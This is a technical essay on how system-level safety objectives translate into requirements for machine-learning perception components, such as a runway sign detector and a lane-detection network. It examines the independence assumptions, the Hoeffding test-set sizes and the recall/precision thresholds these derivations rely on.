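Pai's example is an emergency braking system for aircraft on the ground, adapted from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). Pai considers only its alert, which warns the pilots when they are taxiing towards an area marked with a "No Entry" sign. A camera films the scene ahead, and a neural network tries to detect a sign in each image. A small conventional program then counts the detections in a set of 12 images and confirms the sign if there are enough, consecutive or not.

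The number 12 comes from how fast the aircraft moves and how often the network produces an output. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, the brakes slow the aircraft at 6 m/s², and the system has to detect the sign from at most 85 metres away. Reacting and stopping take about 66 metres, which leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, to collect the images.

The safety objective is based on the severity of a failed alert, which the assessment rates as minor because the pilots are supposed to be looking out for signs anyway. It therefore allows one such failure in 1,000 flight hours. The fault tree gives missed signs a share of 4×10⁻⁴ per flight. The assessment assumes that a flight passes two signs on average, so it halves this to 2×10⁻⁴, which Pai states per taxi operation. In effect, the system is allowed to leave one sign in 5,000 unconfirmed.

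Pai then has to connect that figure to the network, which handles one image at a time. Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in a single image. Suppose that p is the same for all 12 images and that a miss in one image makes a miss in the next neither more nor less likely. The number of misses then follows the binomial distribution. If the program needs six detections, it fails when there are seven misses or more, and the probability of that is

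P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, added up for i = 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images are misses. Setting the result equal to 2×10⁻⁴ and solving for p gives the highest miss rate that the objective allows. It depends heavily on how many detections the program needs:

| Detections needed | Misses that cause a failure | Highest miss rate per image |
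|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 or more | 0.083 |
| 6 | 7 or more | 0.124 |
| 5 | 8 or more | 0.172 |

Pai reads slightly higher limits off a graph for the first and last rows, 0.087 and 0.177, but the middle row agrees. Pai chooses six detections and, to leave a margin, sets the limit at 0.1 misses per image. The network must therefore have a recall of at least 0.9 in tests, which means that an objective tolerating one failure in 5,000 allows the network to miss the sign in one image out of ten.

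One of the ten resulting requirements does not fit the others. It caps the share of misses in a set of 12 images at 0.187, the expected share plus one standard deviation, so three misses exceed the cap. A network that misses exactly one image in ten, independently, would have three or more misses on 11 per cent of approaches, although the program would confirm nearly all of those signs. If the cap applies to the average instead, it adds nothing because it is looser than the limit of 0.1.

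### How many test images the limit needs

Nobody can measure p exactly, because that would require testing the detector on every image the camera might ever record. Developers instead measure the miss rate on a test set and need to know how far it might be from the true rate, and machine learning calls this true rate the generalisation error. Pai proves that the generalisation error of a yes-or-no detector equals its failure probability when every wrong answer counts as one error. The tolerable generalisation error is therefore 0.124, and the measured miss rate may be at most 0.1.

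The gap between the two numbers is 0.024, and Pai allows half of it, 0.012, for the error of the test. Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem about averages of independent samples, then gives the number of samples:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Here ε is the allowed error and δ is the accepted probability that the actual error is larger. With ε = 0.012 and δ = 0.001, the number of test images n is 26,393. If a network misses 10 per cent of these images, its true miss rate is very probably below 11.2 per cent. At a miss rate of 11.2 per cent, the binomial formula gives about one failure in 9,500 signs.

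The inequality holds for any distribution of images, so it requires more images than other methods would. Pai mentions the normal approximation as an alternative, which would require only about 6,800 images at a miss rate near 0.1. Pai also suggests that the formula can give the size of the training set, but this is doubtful because a network's errors on its own training images are not a fair sample of its errors on new ones.

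Independent samples matter more than the choice of formula. *CoDANN II*, a study by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean, calls it a crucial assumption that developers sample their data correctly from the operating conditions, which includes sampling each data point independently. Twelve images of one sign taken within 1.2 seconds are not independent samples. If each sign counts only once, collecting 26,393 samples would take about 13,000 flights with two signs each. Even then, two signs at the same airport would not be fully independent samples, because they share the same weather.

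Real test sets are much less varied than their size suggests. Durand and colleagues tested their runway detector on 3,488 images from only nine flights. They never split a landing's images between training and testing, so the network was not tested on near-copies of its training images. However, a dirty lens or a low sun can still affect all of the nearly 400 images from one flight.

### False alarms and an earlier limit

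Judging by the threshold table, an easy way to help a weak network is to lower the number of detections the program needs. Pai reports that Dmitriev and colleagues did this in the earlier assessment, requiring five detections and allowing a miss rate of up to 0.19. They used the Poisson distribution, another formula for counting random events, and acknowledged that the binomial would be more precise.

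With 12 images, five required detections and a miss rate of 0.19, the binomial formula gives about 4×10⁻⁴ failures per sign, twice the objective. The limit on the miss rate should have been about 0.17. This error is small compared with the ones that follow, but it shows how sensitive such a derivation is, since raising the miss rate by a tenth, from 0.172 to 0.19, doubles the failure rate.

Requiring fewer detections also makes the program more likely to confirm a sign that does not exist. Suppose the network wrongly reports a sign in one out of ten images that contain none, and these errors are independent. Given 12 such images, a program that requires six detections would raise a false alarm about 0.05 per cent of the time, and one that requires five would do so about 0.43 per cent of the time. A taxiing aircraft spends most of its time with no such sign in view, so the program has many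 more chances to raise a false alarm than to miss a sign.

Pai leaves out false alarms. The analysis covers only situations in which a sign is present and assumes that nothing in the scene could be mistaken for one, so a network that answered "sign" to every image would have perfect recall and satisfy all ten requirements. The previous section described the opposite case, a pedestrian detector that satisfies many partial specifications by never reporting anyone. Pai says that omitting false alarms makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be, and plans to add them later.

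The omission also affects the budget, because the 2×10⁻⁴ in Pai's fault tree covers both kinds of sign-detector malfunction, missing a sign and detecting one that isn't there. Giving all of it to missed signs leaves nothing for false alarms. That might be tolerable if the system only issues alerts, since an unnecessary warning mostly just distracts the crew. But if the system also brakes by itself, as the full design can, a false alarm would stop an aircraft on an active taxiway.

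Leaving out false alarms can be reasonable if somebody checks their effects. In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) included both kinds of error in a model of automated driving. They then set false alarms aside for German motorways because they calculated that, at 130 kilometres an hour, a one-second false alarm could cause a severe collision only if the car behind followed at less than 20 metres. Pai offers no comparable calculation for taxiing aircraft.

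### When the misses come together

The binomial formula holds only if misses are independent across images. A network could recognise nine signs out of ten in every image and miss the tenth in every image, perhaps because its paint has faded. Its miss rate per image would still be 0.1, but it would fail on one sign in ten, which is 500 times the objective.

A pattern this extreme is unlikely, but milder ones are nearly as bad. Every network in the following table misses exactly one image in ten on average, so they all meet Pai's limit.

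| How the misses occur | Failures per sign | Compared with the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, with every sign equally difficult | 0.00005 | a quarter |
| 1 sign in 1,000 missed in every image, the rest independently | 0.001 | 5 times |
| In runs that last two images on average | 0.011 | 54 times |
| 1 sign in 10 in glare and missed in 55% of images, the rest in 5% | 0.053 | 260 times |
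| 1 sign in 10 missed in every image | 0.1 | 500 times |

The third row is the easiest to imagine happening. At about ten images a second, a run of two misses lasts a fifth of a second. If misses were independent, the average run would be 1.1 images long. The difference would be hard to notice in a video, but it raises the failure rate about 200-fold. The second row shows that a very small group of difficult signs is enough to raise the failure rate. Those signs add only 0.001 to the miss rate per image, far less than a test accurate to 0.012 can detect.

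The failure rate can be even higher than in the last row. A miss rate of 0.1 means 1.2 misses per sign on average, and each failure requires at least seven misses, so at most 1.2 ÷ 7, or 17 per cent, of signs can fail. By the same arithmetic, guaranteeing the objective without assuming independence would require a miss rate of at most 7/12 of 2×10⁻⁴, or about one miss in 8,600 images. The tolerable rate that Pai derives, 0.124, is roughly 1,000 times as high, and the entire difference is due to the independence assumption.

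The limit is not necessary for safety either. A network might miss the sign in the first five images of every approach, when the sign is furthest away, and detect it in the remaining seven. The program would confirm every sign, even though the network's miss rate would be 0.42 and its recall 0.58, well below the required 0.9.

### Pai's defence

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent. They are successive views of one scene, and the network's output depends only on the current image, so similar images tend to produce similar outputs. Pai maintains that the images are at least identically distributed, but this is also only approximately true, because the sign grows larger as the aircraft approaches.

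Pai's defence is that it assumes independence only when setting the numbers in the requirements. Developers must verify the finished component with realistic, correlated data against every requirement, including the original one that the system fail to confirm fewer than 2×10⁻⁴ of signs. Pai adds that random misses lie between the ideal of a network that is always right and the worst case of one that is consistently wrong. From this Pai concludes that the requirements meet the objective "by construction" and that any network verified to satisfy them will meet it too.

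The distinction is sound, but the conclusion holds only because the original objective is on the list. A network that passes a direct test of the objective meets it, whatever its miss rate per image. Without that test, the other items on the list do not guarantee that the objective is met, as the table shows. It does not help that random misses fall somewhere between perfection and constant failure, because a network with the same average miss rate can do worse than random misses would.

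In terms of the refinement rule from the first section, the specification S is the limit of 0.1 together with the six-of-12 program, and the requirement R is the objective. S implies R only under the assumption K that misses are independent, which Pai grants is false. The limit per image is therefore a design target, not strictly a refinement. It is still useful because it gives the people training the network a rough idea of how good the network has to be. If the network misses 30 per cent of images, they can train it further before anyone records a full approach for the final test.

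Developers have to count failures over whole approaches, because reporting the recall does not show that the objective is met. For 99.9 per cent confidence, they would need about 34,500 independent signs without a failure. That is only about a third more than the 26,393 independent images needed to establish the miss rate, so testing images one at a time saves little work once the images have to be independent.

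To Pai's credit, the assumption is written down, where a reviewer can find it and object. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) reviews the assumptions behind published guarantees for computer-controlled physical systems. It found that explicit assumptions about perception were less common in safety guarantees than in guarantees of feasibility or performance, and concluded that the link from reliable perception to safety often stays implicit.

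Durand and colleagues' runway detector shows how easy it is to skip this conversion. Its target is 10⁻⁴ failures per approach. To estimate the failure rate, they searched simulated combinations of distance and approach angle for failures, then weighted those failures by how often the combinations occur. They estimated 5.8×10⁻³ in a demonstration that they stopped early, and suggested meeting the target by switching the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway. But each simulated test uses a single image from one distance and angle, so the estimate is a failure rate per image. They compared it with the target per approach without a formula to connect the two.

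### The same calculation for a car

Engineers of automated cars have faced the same problem. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) set out to relate the probability of a crash to the errors of a perception component, using the example of a car approaching a stopped vehicle. A neural network processes lidar data ten times a second to detect vehicles, and a tracking program drops a vehicle only after nine misses in a row. From physics and simulation, they calculated that the car could then stop braking for just under half a second, or five more frames, and still avoid a crash. A crash therefore requires at least 14 misses, out of a maximum of 55 frames during the approach.

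They measured a miss rate of 5.2 per cent in ordinary scenes on public recordings from a German city. They used 6.7 per cent to allow for sampling error. If misses are independent, the binomial probability of 14 or more misses is about 1.15×10⁻⁵. If the misses all came from vehicles that the network never detects, the probability would be 0.067, nearly 6,000 times as high.

Salay and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that errors are independent for typical cars but not for unusual ones, because if the network misses an unusual car once, it will probably miss it in every later frame too. They also show that independence depends on the cause of the error. They treat errors due to rain as independent because rain disturbs each measurement differently, whereas a highly reflective car body causes the same error every time.

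Their remedy is to divide the situations by the conditions that affect perception and give each its own miss rate and, where necessary, its own formula. The total is then

P(dangerous misses) = Σ P(dangerous misses | condition) × P(condition).

This would work well for the signs in glare in the earlier table. Measuring them separately would give a miss rate of 0.55 instead of hiding it in an average of 0.1, and the formula would show that the system fails on about half of those signs. But developers have to think of glare first, and any condition they don't identify stays in the ordinary group, where the formula treats its misses as independent.

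Dividing the data also leaves less of it for each condition. Salay and colleagues separated crowded scenes, expecting more misses there, but had only 67 such frames. The measured miss rate in those frames was 4.5 per cent, slightly lower than in ordinary scenes, but with so few frames the allowance for sampling error raised it to 11 per cent. The calculated risk rises steeply with the miss rate, so this increase was most of the reason that crowded scenes accounted for almost nine-tenths of the risk, although they made up less than a twentieth of the data.

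Oboril and colleagues relied on another kind of independence, between perception errors and dangerous situations. They wanted an automated car to have a collision at most once in a million hours, a tenth of the rate they gave for severe accidents with human drivers. They multiplied the rate of perception errors by the probability of a situation where such an error would cause a collision, and concluded that the error rate on German motorways must stay below 10⁻⁵. Multiplying is correct only if errors are no more common in dangerous situations than elsewhere. Salay and colleagues give a reason to doubt this: rain both reduces visibility and makes the road slippery.

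### Models of errors that last

Other researchers have tried to model the correlation between frames instead of assuming independence. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that whether a detector finds an object depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings, so an object detected in one frame is more likely to be detected in the next. It gives each object a hidden state, detectable or not, that can change between frames with a fixed probability. This is a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Independence is the special case in which the current state doesn't affect the next.

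Such a model replaces Pai's single number with two: the long-run share of missed frames and the average length of a gap. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) sets them separately, with gaps of up to ten seconds, and runs a simulated car at least 30 times with each combination. The third row of the table above comes from a model of this kind, with a share of 0.1 and an average gap of two images.

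How much the gaps matter depends on the rest of the system. A controller that brakes late but hard can tolerate a gap that would make a program that just counts to six fail. *PEM* (2023), a later study of simulated perception errors, found that long gaps might be only slightly more worrying than scattered misses. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), which inserted false perceptions into an automated driving system, found that their frequency and persistence both significantly changed the effect on safety. Accidents were not significantly more or less likely when 1 or 5 per cent of perceptions were false than when none were.

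Correlation also undermines the fault tree from which Pai's objective comes. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) points out that the numbers in a fault tree rely on the basic events being independent, and a shared cause can make them dependent. It proposes a diagram in which engineers draw the shared causes, such as fog that could lead to errors in the camera and the lidar at once. Like the division by conditions, this helps only with the causes that engineers know about.

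There is some evidence that assuming independence can be harmless. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) studied a system that keeps a set of possible states of the scene instead of committing to one. In an artificial test, a single disturbance corrupted several features at once, while the system treated them as independent. The probability it assigned to its set was never more than 4.4 percentage points from the true value, but the set became vaguer, growing to as much as 4.6 times the necessary size. That would be a good trade-off for many purposes, but an error of 4.4 percentage points is 220 times Pai's whole objective.

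To use any of these models for the runway sign, developers would have to measure how long the network's misses last. They would need recordings of complete approaches, with the images in order. They couldn't calculate the duration from recall, because recall doesn't depend on the order of the images.

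## From a lane-departure requirement to recall and precision

Developers of Pai's sign detector can test the original objective directly by counting the signs that the system fails to confirm. Many safety requirements concern events too rare to count, so developers have to rely on links between the requirement and things they can measure. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives such links for a car that steers itself along the middle of its lane. They start with a limit of one lane departure in 100 million hours and end with the recall and precision of a neural network.

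Published chains of this kind are rare. Salay and colleagues wrote in 2022 that safety arguments for automated driving stated their requirements for the whole system, and that proposed arguments for perception networks were not linked to those requirements. The York team calls its work the first detailed case study of traceable requirements for an ML component, though some of the same researchers had made an earlier attempt. In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) derived requirements on data and training for a car that has to detect pedestrians.

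The lane study is short and leaves its full derivations to a longer version, so a step it omits is not necessarily wrong. But it gives numbers at nearly every level, so a reader can check whether each requirement guarantees the one above it.

### From the lane to the camera

Automated lane centring steers continuously to keep a car within its lane. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, identified five safety goals for a generic lane-centring system. The York study examines a single requirement, that the car stays within a safe drivable area. Its car is 1.8 metres wide and travels at a constant 31 metres per second (112 km/h) in a lane 3.7 metres wide, without overtaking. A neural network finds the lane markings in each camera image, a tracking program uses them to estimate the car's distance from the lane centre, and a controller steers the car.

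| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Whole car | Stay within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | Lateral error above 0.66 m for no more than 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7×10⁻⁹ per hour; no extrapolation for longer than 0.94 seconds |
| Lane-detection component | Limits on position errors, false detections, missed markings and long runs of frames without a detection |
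| Network | Accuracy at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995, average squared position error below 0.66 |

The 0.66 metres is easy to justify because a car in the centre of the lane has 0.95 metres of room on each side. If the tracker's estimate is wrong by 0.66 metres and the controller follows it, the car drives 0.66 metres off centre and still has 0.29 metres to spare. This reasoning holds if the safe area is the lane and the controller keeps the car within 0.29 metres of its target position.

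The 143 frames are harder to justify. The component may go fewer than 94 frames without a detection, which matches the 0.94 seconds allowed for extrapolation if the camera takes 100 images a second. At that rate, 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, in which the car travels 44 metres. The requirement does not limit how large the error may be during this time. If a wrong estimate could make the car accelerate sideways at 3 m/s², the study's maximum acceleration, the car would use up its 0.95 metres in 0.8 seconds and move 3 metres in 1.43 seconds. Justifying the 143 frames therefore requires another assumption about how gently the controller reacts to a sudden large error.

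The word "consecutive" causes another problem, because one good frame restarts the count. The error could exceed 0.66 metres in 143 of every 144 frames without violating the requirement, yet no controller could steer the car back to the centre in the hundredth of a second that one good frame lasts. The people who set the requirement presumably wanted the estimate to stay good for long enough to correct the car's position, but they did not write that down. This intent is lost before anyone introduces a neural network, so machine learning is not the cause.

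### A syntax for requirements on an ML component

At the next level, Shahbeigi and colleagues begin with a conventional sentence. When lane markings are visible, the lane detector shall output their positions to the tracker. They consider this inadequate for a component that will sometimes be wrong, because it does not specify how wrong, how often or for how long. Their own syntax has a slot for each of these:

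{context} [condition] [metric] SHALL [relation] [acceptance criteria] [input number] [probability of failure] [confidence]

The context is the part of the ODD in which the requirement applies. The metric is a quantity developers can measure from the network's output, and the acceptance criterion is the limit on that quantity. The input number is the number of frames over which developers evaluate the metric. A requirement for the lane detector might read: in dry, sunny conditions, when markings are visible, the lateral error shall not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, with a stated probability of failure and a stated confidence.

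To fill in the slots, engineers must make decisions that the conventional sentence leaves open. For the input number, they must decide whether one bad frame matters or only a long run of them. According to the study, isolated errors may be harmless and sustained ones may be dangerous, and it includes separate component requirements for false detections, missed markings and persistent failures. It also sets a minimum length of 30 centimetres, which may change after tests, to keep the detector from mistaking debris or scraps of worn paint for lane markings.

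However, a slot does not define the quantity that goes in it. The study describes confidence both as the share of time for which a condition must hold and as a reflection of uncertainty about the requirement, and defers further discussion. The probability of failure could be per frame, per run of frames or per hour of driving, and this ambiguity affects the numbers later.

The syntax extends the template of FRET, a NASA tool that turns structured English into formal logic. Shahbeigi and colleagues describe FRET as designed for deterministic components, but *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) has since added probabilities to it. In one of the paper's aviation examples, a system must detect an aircraft or vehicle intruding on the runway with a probability above 0.99 *at the next time point*. In another, it must *eventually* detect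 the correct runway exit with the same probability. The tool translates each sentence into a logical formula, so the two timings cannot be confused. Such formulas would have made the York requirements easier to compare, but would not have made one follow from another.

### Where 0.973 and 0.889 come from

The people who train a network need targets they can measure on a test set. The study's first target is accuracy, the share of all answers ("marking" or "no marking") that are right. Shahbeigi and colleagues derive it from the requirement that the probability of errors persisting over 143 frames stay below 6×10⁻¹⁰. Because successive images are similar, they assume that errors become more likely over time, with a growth factor of 1.05. They obtain a maximum error rate of 0.027 per frame, or an accuracy of at least 0.973.

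The study does not write out the formula, but the following reconstruction reproduces the result. Let p be the probability that the first frame is wrong, and let each further wrong frame be 5 per cent more likely than the one before: 1.05p, 1.05²p and so on. The probability that all 143 are wrong is the product of these terms:

p¹⁴³ × 1.05^(143×142/2) = 6×10⁻¹⁰, which gives p = 0.027.

If this is the calculation, it becomes invalid about halfway through. The growing term is a probability and cannot exceed 1, but it passes 1 after about 74 frames and reaches about 27 by the last frame. Capping every term at 1 would raise the permitted error rate from 0.027 to about 0.24, so in this respect the mistake makes the requirement stricter than it should be under the model.

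The model also sets the chance of consecutive errors too low at first. After one wrong frame, it gives the next frame, taken a hundredth of a second later and almost identical, only a 2.8 per cent probability of being wrong. This is close to Pai's assumption for the runway sign that errors are independent. If errors instead come in runs of random length, with the same chance of ending at every frame, and 2.7 per cent of frames are wrong overall, the target of 6×10⁻¹⁰ is missed once the average run is longer than about nine frames, or 0.09 seconds. A shadow or a patch of worn paint could easily confuse a detector for longer than that. The study calls the growth model conservative but gives no measurements to support the factor of 1.05.

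The target's unit is unclear. An hour at 100 frames a second contains about 2,500 separate stretches of 143 frames. If each stretch had a probability of 6×10⁻¹⁰ of being wrong in every frame, such failures would occur about 1.5×10⁻⁶ times an hour, about 320 times as often as the perception requirement allows. The study bases the component's failure probability on published failure statistics for parts of automated cars, but it does not show how 6×10⁻¹⁰ follows from the hourly limit.

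Shahbeigi and colleagues derive 0.973, then balance it against "architectural mitigations and offline validation results" and choose 0.889 as a practical lower bound. This allows errors in 11.1 per cent of frames, four times the derived rate. There may be good reasons for this choice. For example, the tracker can bridge short gaps, and a network that misses a marking for a few frames may do no harm. But the study does not calculate how much the tracker helps, and its growth model cannot be used to find out, because at an error rate of 0.111 the reconstructed formula gives about 4×10⁷⁸, which cannot be a probability. The figure of 0.889 was therefore chosen by judgement rather than derived from the hazard.

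The study requires developers to remove any fault that makes the network fail every time on a particular input or because of a gap in the training data, however low the overall error rate. It also requires them to repeat the safety process after any reproducible failure in validation. This is sensible for blind spots, but once a network has stopped learning, all its test errors are reproducible. Read literally, the rule would reject any network with an accuracy below 100 per cent. The study does not explain how to distinguish a blind spot from an ordinary error, which developers would need to know to apply the rule.

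### Recall, precision and the missing order of frames

A poor detector can still have high accuracy if most frames have the same right answer, so Shahbeigi and colleagues add recall and precision. Errors of both kinds together may affect at most 2.7 per cent of frames, the figure from the growth model. At most 79.8 per cent of frames may have no detection, whether because the network missed a marking or because there was none. They explore combinations of errors within these limits and arrive at a recall above 0.910 and a precision above 0.995.

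The 79.8 per cent comes from a different model, which treats the frames as independent and has no growth factor. Raising 79.8 per cent to the 94th power gives 6×10⁻¹⁰. With the same 5 per cent growth as before, the limit would have been about 8 per cent. The limit also depends partly on an assumption about where the car drives, because even a perfect detector would exceed it on a stretch of road where the paint has worn away.

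More seriously, a network with the required recall and precision may exceed the 2.7 per cent. If a marking is present in every frame, a recall of 0.910 allows the network to miss it in 9 per cent of them. A network that only just meets both thresholds keeps its errors below 2.7 per cent only if markings are present in no more than about 29 per cent of frames. It satisfies the other limit as well only if they are present in at least 22 per cent. The study does not state any such assumption, and a forward-facing camera on a motorway should have markings in view most of the time.

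The same arithmetic makes the accuracy requirement redundant. Any network with a recall above 0.910 and a precision above 0.995 has an accuracy above 0.905, however common markings are, so it also exceeds the disputed threshold of 0.889.

As with the runway sign, these measures ignore the order of the frames, and the chain of requirements loses more of its intent here than anywhere else. The perception requirement concerns runs of 143 frames, and one of the component requirements concerns runs of 94. Both are meant to prevent sustained failure, but none of the four network requirements refers to consecutive frames. With a marking always in view, a network with a recall of just over 0.910 could miss it for more than five minutes of every hour. Recall would be the same whether those minutes were split into thousands of harmless gaps or formed a single fatal one.

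Testing the original objective as well, as Pai recommends, is not practical here. To show with 99.9 per cent confidence that perception fails less than 4.7×10⁻⁹ times an hour, developers would need about 1.5 billion hours of driving without a failure. They therefore have to rely on intermediate requirements, which need to preserve whatever makes the failure dangerous. A limit on the length of gaps, measured on recordings with the frames in order, would come closer to doing that than recall does.

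Recall and precision also count all errors of one kind equally, although some are more dangerous than others. The study distinguishes three kinds of false marking: one where no marking exists, one further away than the real marking, and one closer. According to the study, the first and third kinds are more dangerous, as are missed markings, because they can make the car drift sideways or leave the road. It recommends that these differences guide the thresholds, but a single precision of 0.995 gives a developer no reason to avoid the dangerous false markings more than the others.

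### An average of squared errors

The last network requirement concerns markings that the network detects but puts in the wrong place. The study measures this with the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared distances between each detected marking and the real one. Because the distances are squared, one error of 2 metres counts as much as four errors of 1 metre. The mean squared error has to be below 0.66, and the study states that this aligns with the perception requirement of 0.66 metres.

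The limits on lateral error and mean squared error are both 0.66, but the first is in metres and the second is in square metres. A mean squared error of 0.66 m² corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 metres. A network that placed the whole lane 0.8 metres too far to the left in every image would have a mean squared error of 0.64 m² and pass. Its lateral error would exceed 0.66 metres in every frame, although the perception requirement allows this for only 143 frames. The equivalent limit on mean squared error would have been 0.66², or about 0.44 m².

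Correcting the unit would still allow large errors in some images, because the limit applies only to the average. A network could place the markings perfectly in 98 per cent of images and 4 metres off, more than the width of a lane, in the rest. Its mean squared error would be 0.32 m², well within even the corrected limit. In a five-minute recording, the bad images could be 600 consecutive frames.

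The requirement refers to detections "left and right, per image", which could also mean that the limit applies to each image separately. This reading is better because, with the corrected unit, it would be sound if the tracker takes the midpoint between the two markings. The squared error of the midpoint is never larger than the average of the two squared errors, so a limit of 0.44 m² in each image would keep the midpoint within 0.66 metres.

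### Dividing up the operating conditions

All these numbers apply to one partial operational domain (POD), a subset of the ODD's conditions that Shahbeigi and colleagues call POD₀. They arrange the attributes of the ODD in a tree, with branches for scenery, environmental conditions and moving objects, and change them step by step. If POD₀ has sunny weather, POD₁ might be the same with rain, and merging the two gives a domain that covers both. They continue until the merged domain covers everything in the ODD that affects the network. Engineers can leave out an attribute such as air temperature if it is irrelevant to lane detection, but they have to record the omission.

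Each requirement for the network then comes with a list of the PODs in which it must hold. AMLAS, York's guidance on assuring machine learning, suggests developing performance and robustness requirements separately, whereas here robustness means meeting the performance requirements in every POD on the list. This part of the method is sound, because if recall is above 0.910 in each POD, it is above 0.910 in all of them together, however often each occurs.

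The difficulty is the number of domains. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) works through an example for faults and disturbances affecting a car's camera. It sorts the causes into five groups: differences in manufacture, ageing, usage, the environment and interactions with the rest of the car. Each cause has a few possible states. For example, a scratch on the lens might be insignificant, tolerable or bad enough to impair detection. The states of the six usage causes could combine in 144 ways, or 108 once contradictory combinations are removed. The other groups have 72, 36, 12 and 24 combinations.

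That makes 252 situations if engineers consider each group separately. But a scratched lens and low light are in different groups, and together they may be much worse than either alone. Combining all five groups would give about 81 million situations, before anyone adds weather or types of road. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues use illustrative expert judgements, do not test their proposal on a network, and leave the choice of the most critical domains to future work. Until someone makes that choice, it is hard to ensure that the domains together cover the ODD, as they are meant to. Like any division by conditions, the grid also omits conditions nobody thought of, although engineers following the lane study would revise the tree when they discover another attribute.

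Later work has made some of the missing elements more precise. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) deals with a network that detects objects with lidar. The system rejects detections that are too uncertain, and a target limits the share of wrong ones among those it accepts. This target must hold under every condition of the ODD. Developers use recorded data to choose the uncertainty cut-off so that the share stays below the limit with a chosen probability, which gives the confidence slot in the York syntax a definite meaning. But the target is again an average over frames, so it would not show whether the wrong detections came one at a time or all together.

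### Traceable links and valid links

A link is traceable if the reason for it is recorded, but it is valid only if it also satisfies the refinement rule from the first section. The lane study's links are traceable from the perception requirements downwards. Its summary table links the perception requirements to the component's requirements, and those to the network's, and lists the paragraph that justifies each link. The table has no column of reasons for the step from the whole car to perception.

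Some of the recorded reasons do not support their links. For example, the table links the limit on long runs without a detection to the limit on squared position error, but the paragraph it cites derives the position limit only from the tolerance of 0.66 metres and does not mention runs. Such runs could hardly be a basis for the position limit, because a position error exists only where the network has detected something.

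Faulty links also occur outside machine learning. *TVR* (2025), which is about requirements for conventional car systems, describes links that people draw to the wrong requirement or fail to update when a requirement changes. It attributes the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter to missing traceability, because one piece of software produced imperial units when the mission required metric ones. The confusion of metres with square metres in the lane study is a similar mistake, but it remained even though the link was recorded, so somebody still has to check that recorded links are correct.

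Developers cannot complete that check for a network by tracing the requirement to code. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that they can trace a requirement to training data, learning parameters and test cases, but typically not to the part of the network that fulfils it. They can show that the network handled particular examples, but not that it will do so in general. The paper suggests adding tests, or rewriting the requirement to state more clearly which cases the network can and cannot detect, though this may restrict how the network can be used.

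In an earlier survey of the field, Shahbeigi and Hawkins, who also co-wrote the lane study, set a stricter standard than a table of links. They wrote, much as Kelly had, that engineers must justify why the requirements at each level are adequate and sufficient. They also warned that high recall does not translate directly into safety. By their standard, the reasons are recorded in the lane study but have not yet been shown to be sufficient.

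The study's openness is still valuable, because a reviewer could not have checked a recall requirement of 0.910 stated without its derivation. Since the study reports the 143 frames, the factor of 1.05 and the target of 6×10⁻¹⁰, readers can redo the arithmetic and find the steps that fail. Some of those steps can be fixed by changing a unit or adding an assumption, but restoring the limit on consecutive errors would take more work. Shahbeigi and colleagues promised follow-up papers with the full derivations, a treatment of confidence and requirements on the training data, but a version that fixes the failing steps does not appear to have been published by early December 2026.

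## Accuracy scores and training losses as substitutes for the safety requirement

Shahbeigi and colleagues derived their thresholds for recall and precision from a limit on lane departures. Most developers of perception networks skip this step. They train a detector to minimize a standard loss, compare it with other detectors on a standard accuracy score, and take a better score as a sign of a safer car. Whether that is justified depends on which errors the score counts and how heavily it weights them.

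### How mean average precision is computed

An object detector for driving outputs a set of three-dimensional boxes, each with a type, such as "car", and a confidence score. People label the same scene with the true boxes. To decide whether an output box counts as a detection, many benchmarks compute its intersection over union (IoU) with a true box:

IoU = volume inside both boxes ÷ volume inside at least one of them.

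IoU is 1 when the boxes coincide and 0 when they do not overlap. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.5 and 0.7 as the usual thresholds. A predicted box whose IoU reaches the threshold counts as a correct detection, and any other predicted box counts as a false positive.

Precision and recall depend on the confidence threshold for counting a box, so average precision combines the results across all thresholds. The evaluator goes through the boxes from most to least confident and plots precision against recall. Average precision is the area under this curve. Suppose a scene contains four cars. In order of confidence, the detector's boxes are right, right, wrong and right, and it misses one car. Precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75, and 0 beyond that. The average precision is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69.

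Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precision values for all types of object. An improvement for construction vehicles therefore raises mAP as much as an equal improvement for pedestrians.

The result in the example is the same whichever car the detector missed. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, point out that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane costs as much recall as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. They estimate how hard the car would have to brake for a missed object. If the object moves at constant speed, their formula reduces to

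a = v² / (2(R − vt)),

where v is the closing speed, R the distance and t the reaction time. At a closing speed of 10 m/s and with their reaction time of 0.3 seconds, an object 10 metres ahead requires braking at 7.1 m/s², which is an emergency stop. At 50 metres, 1.1 m/s² is enough.

### Two boxes around a truck

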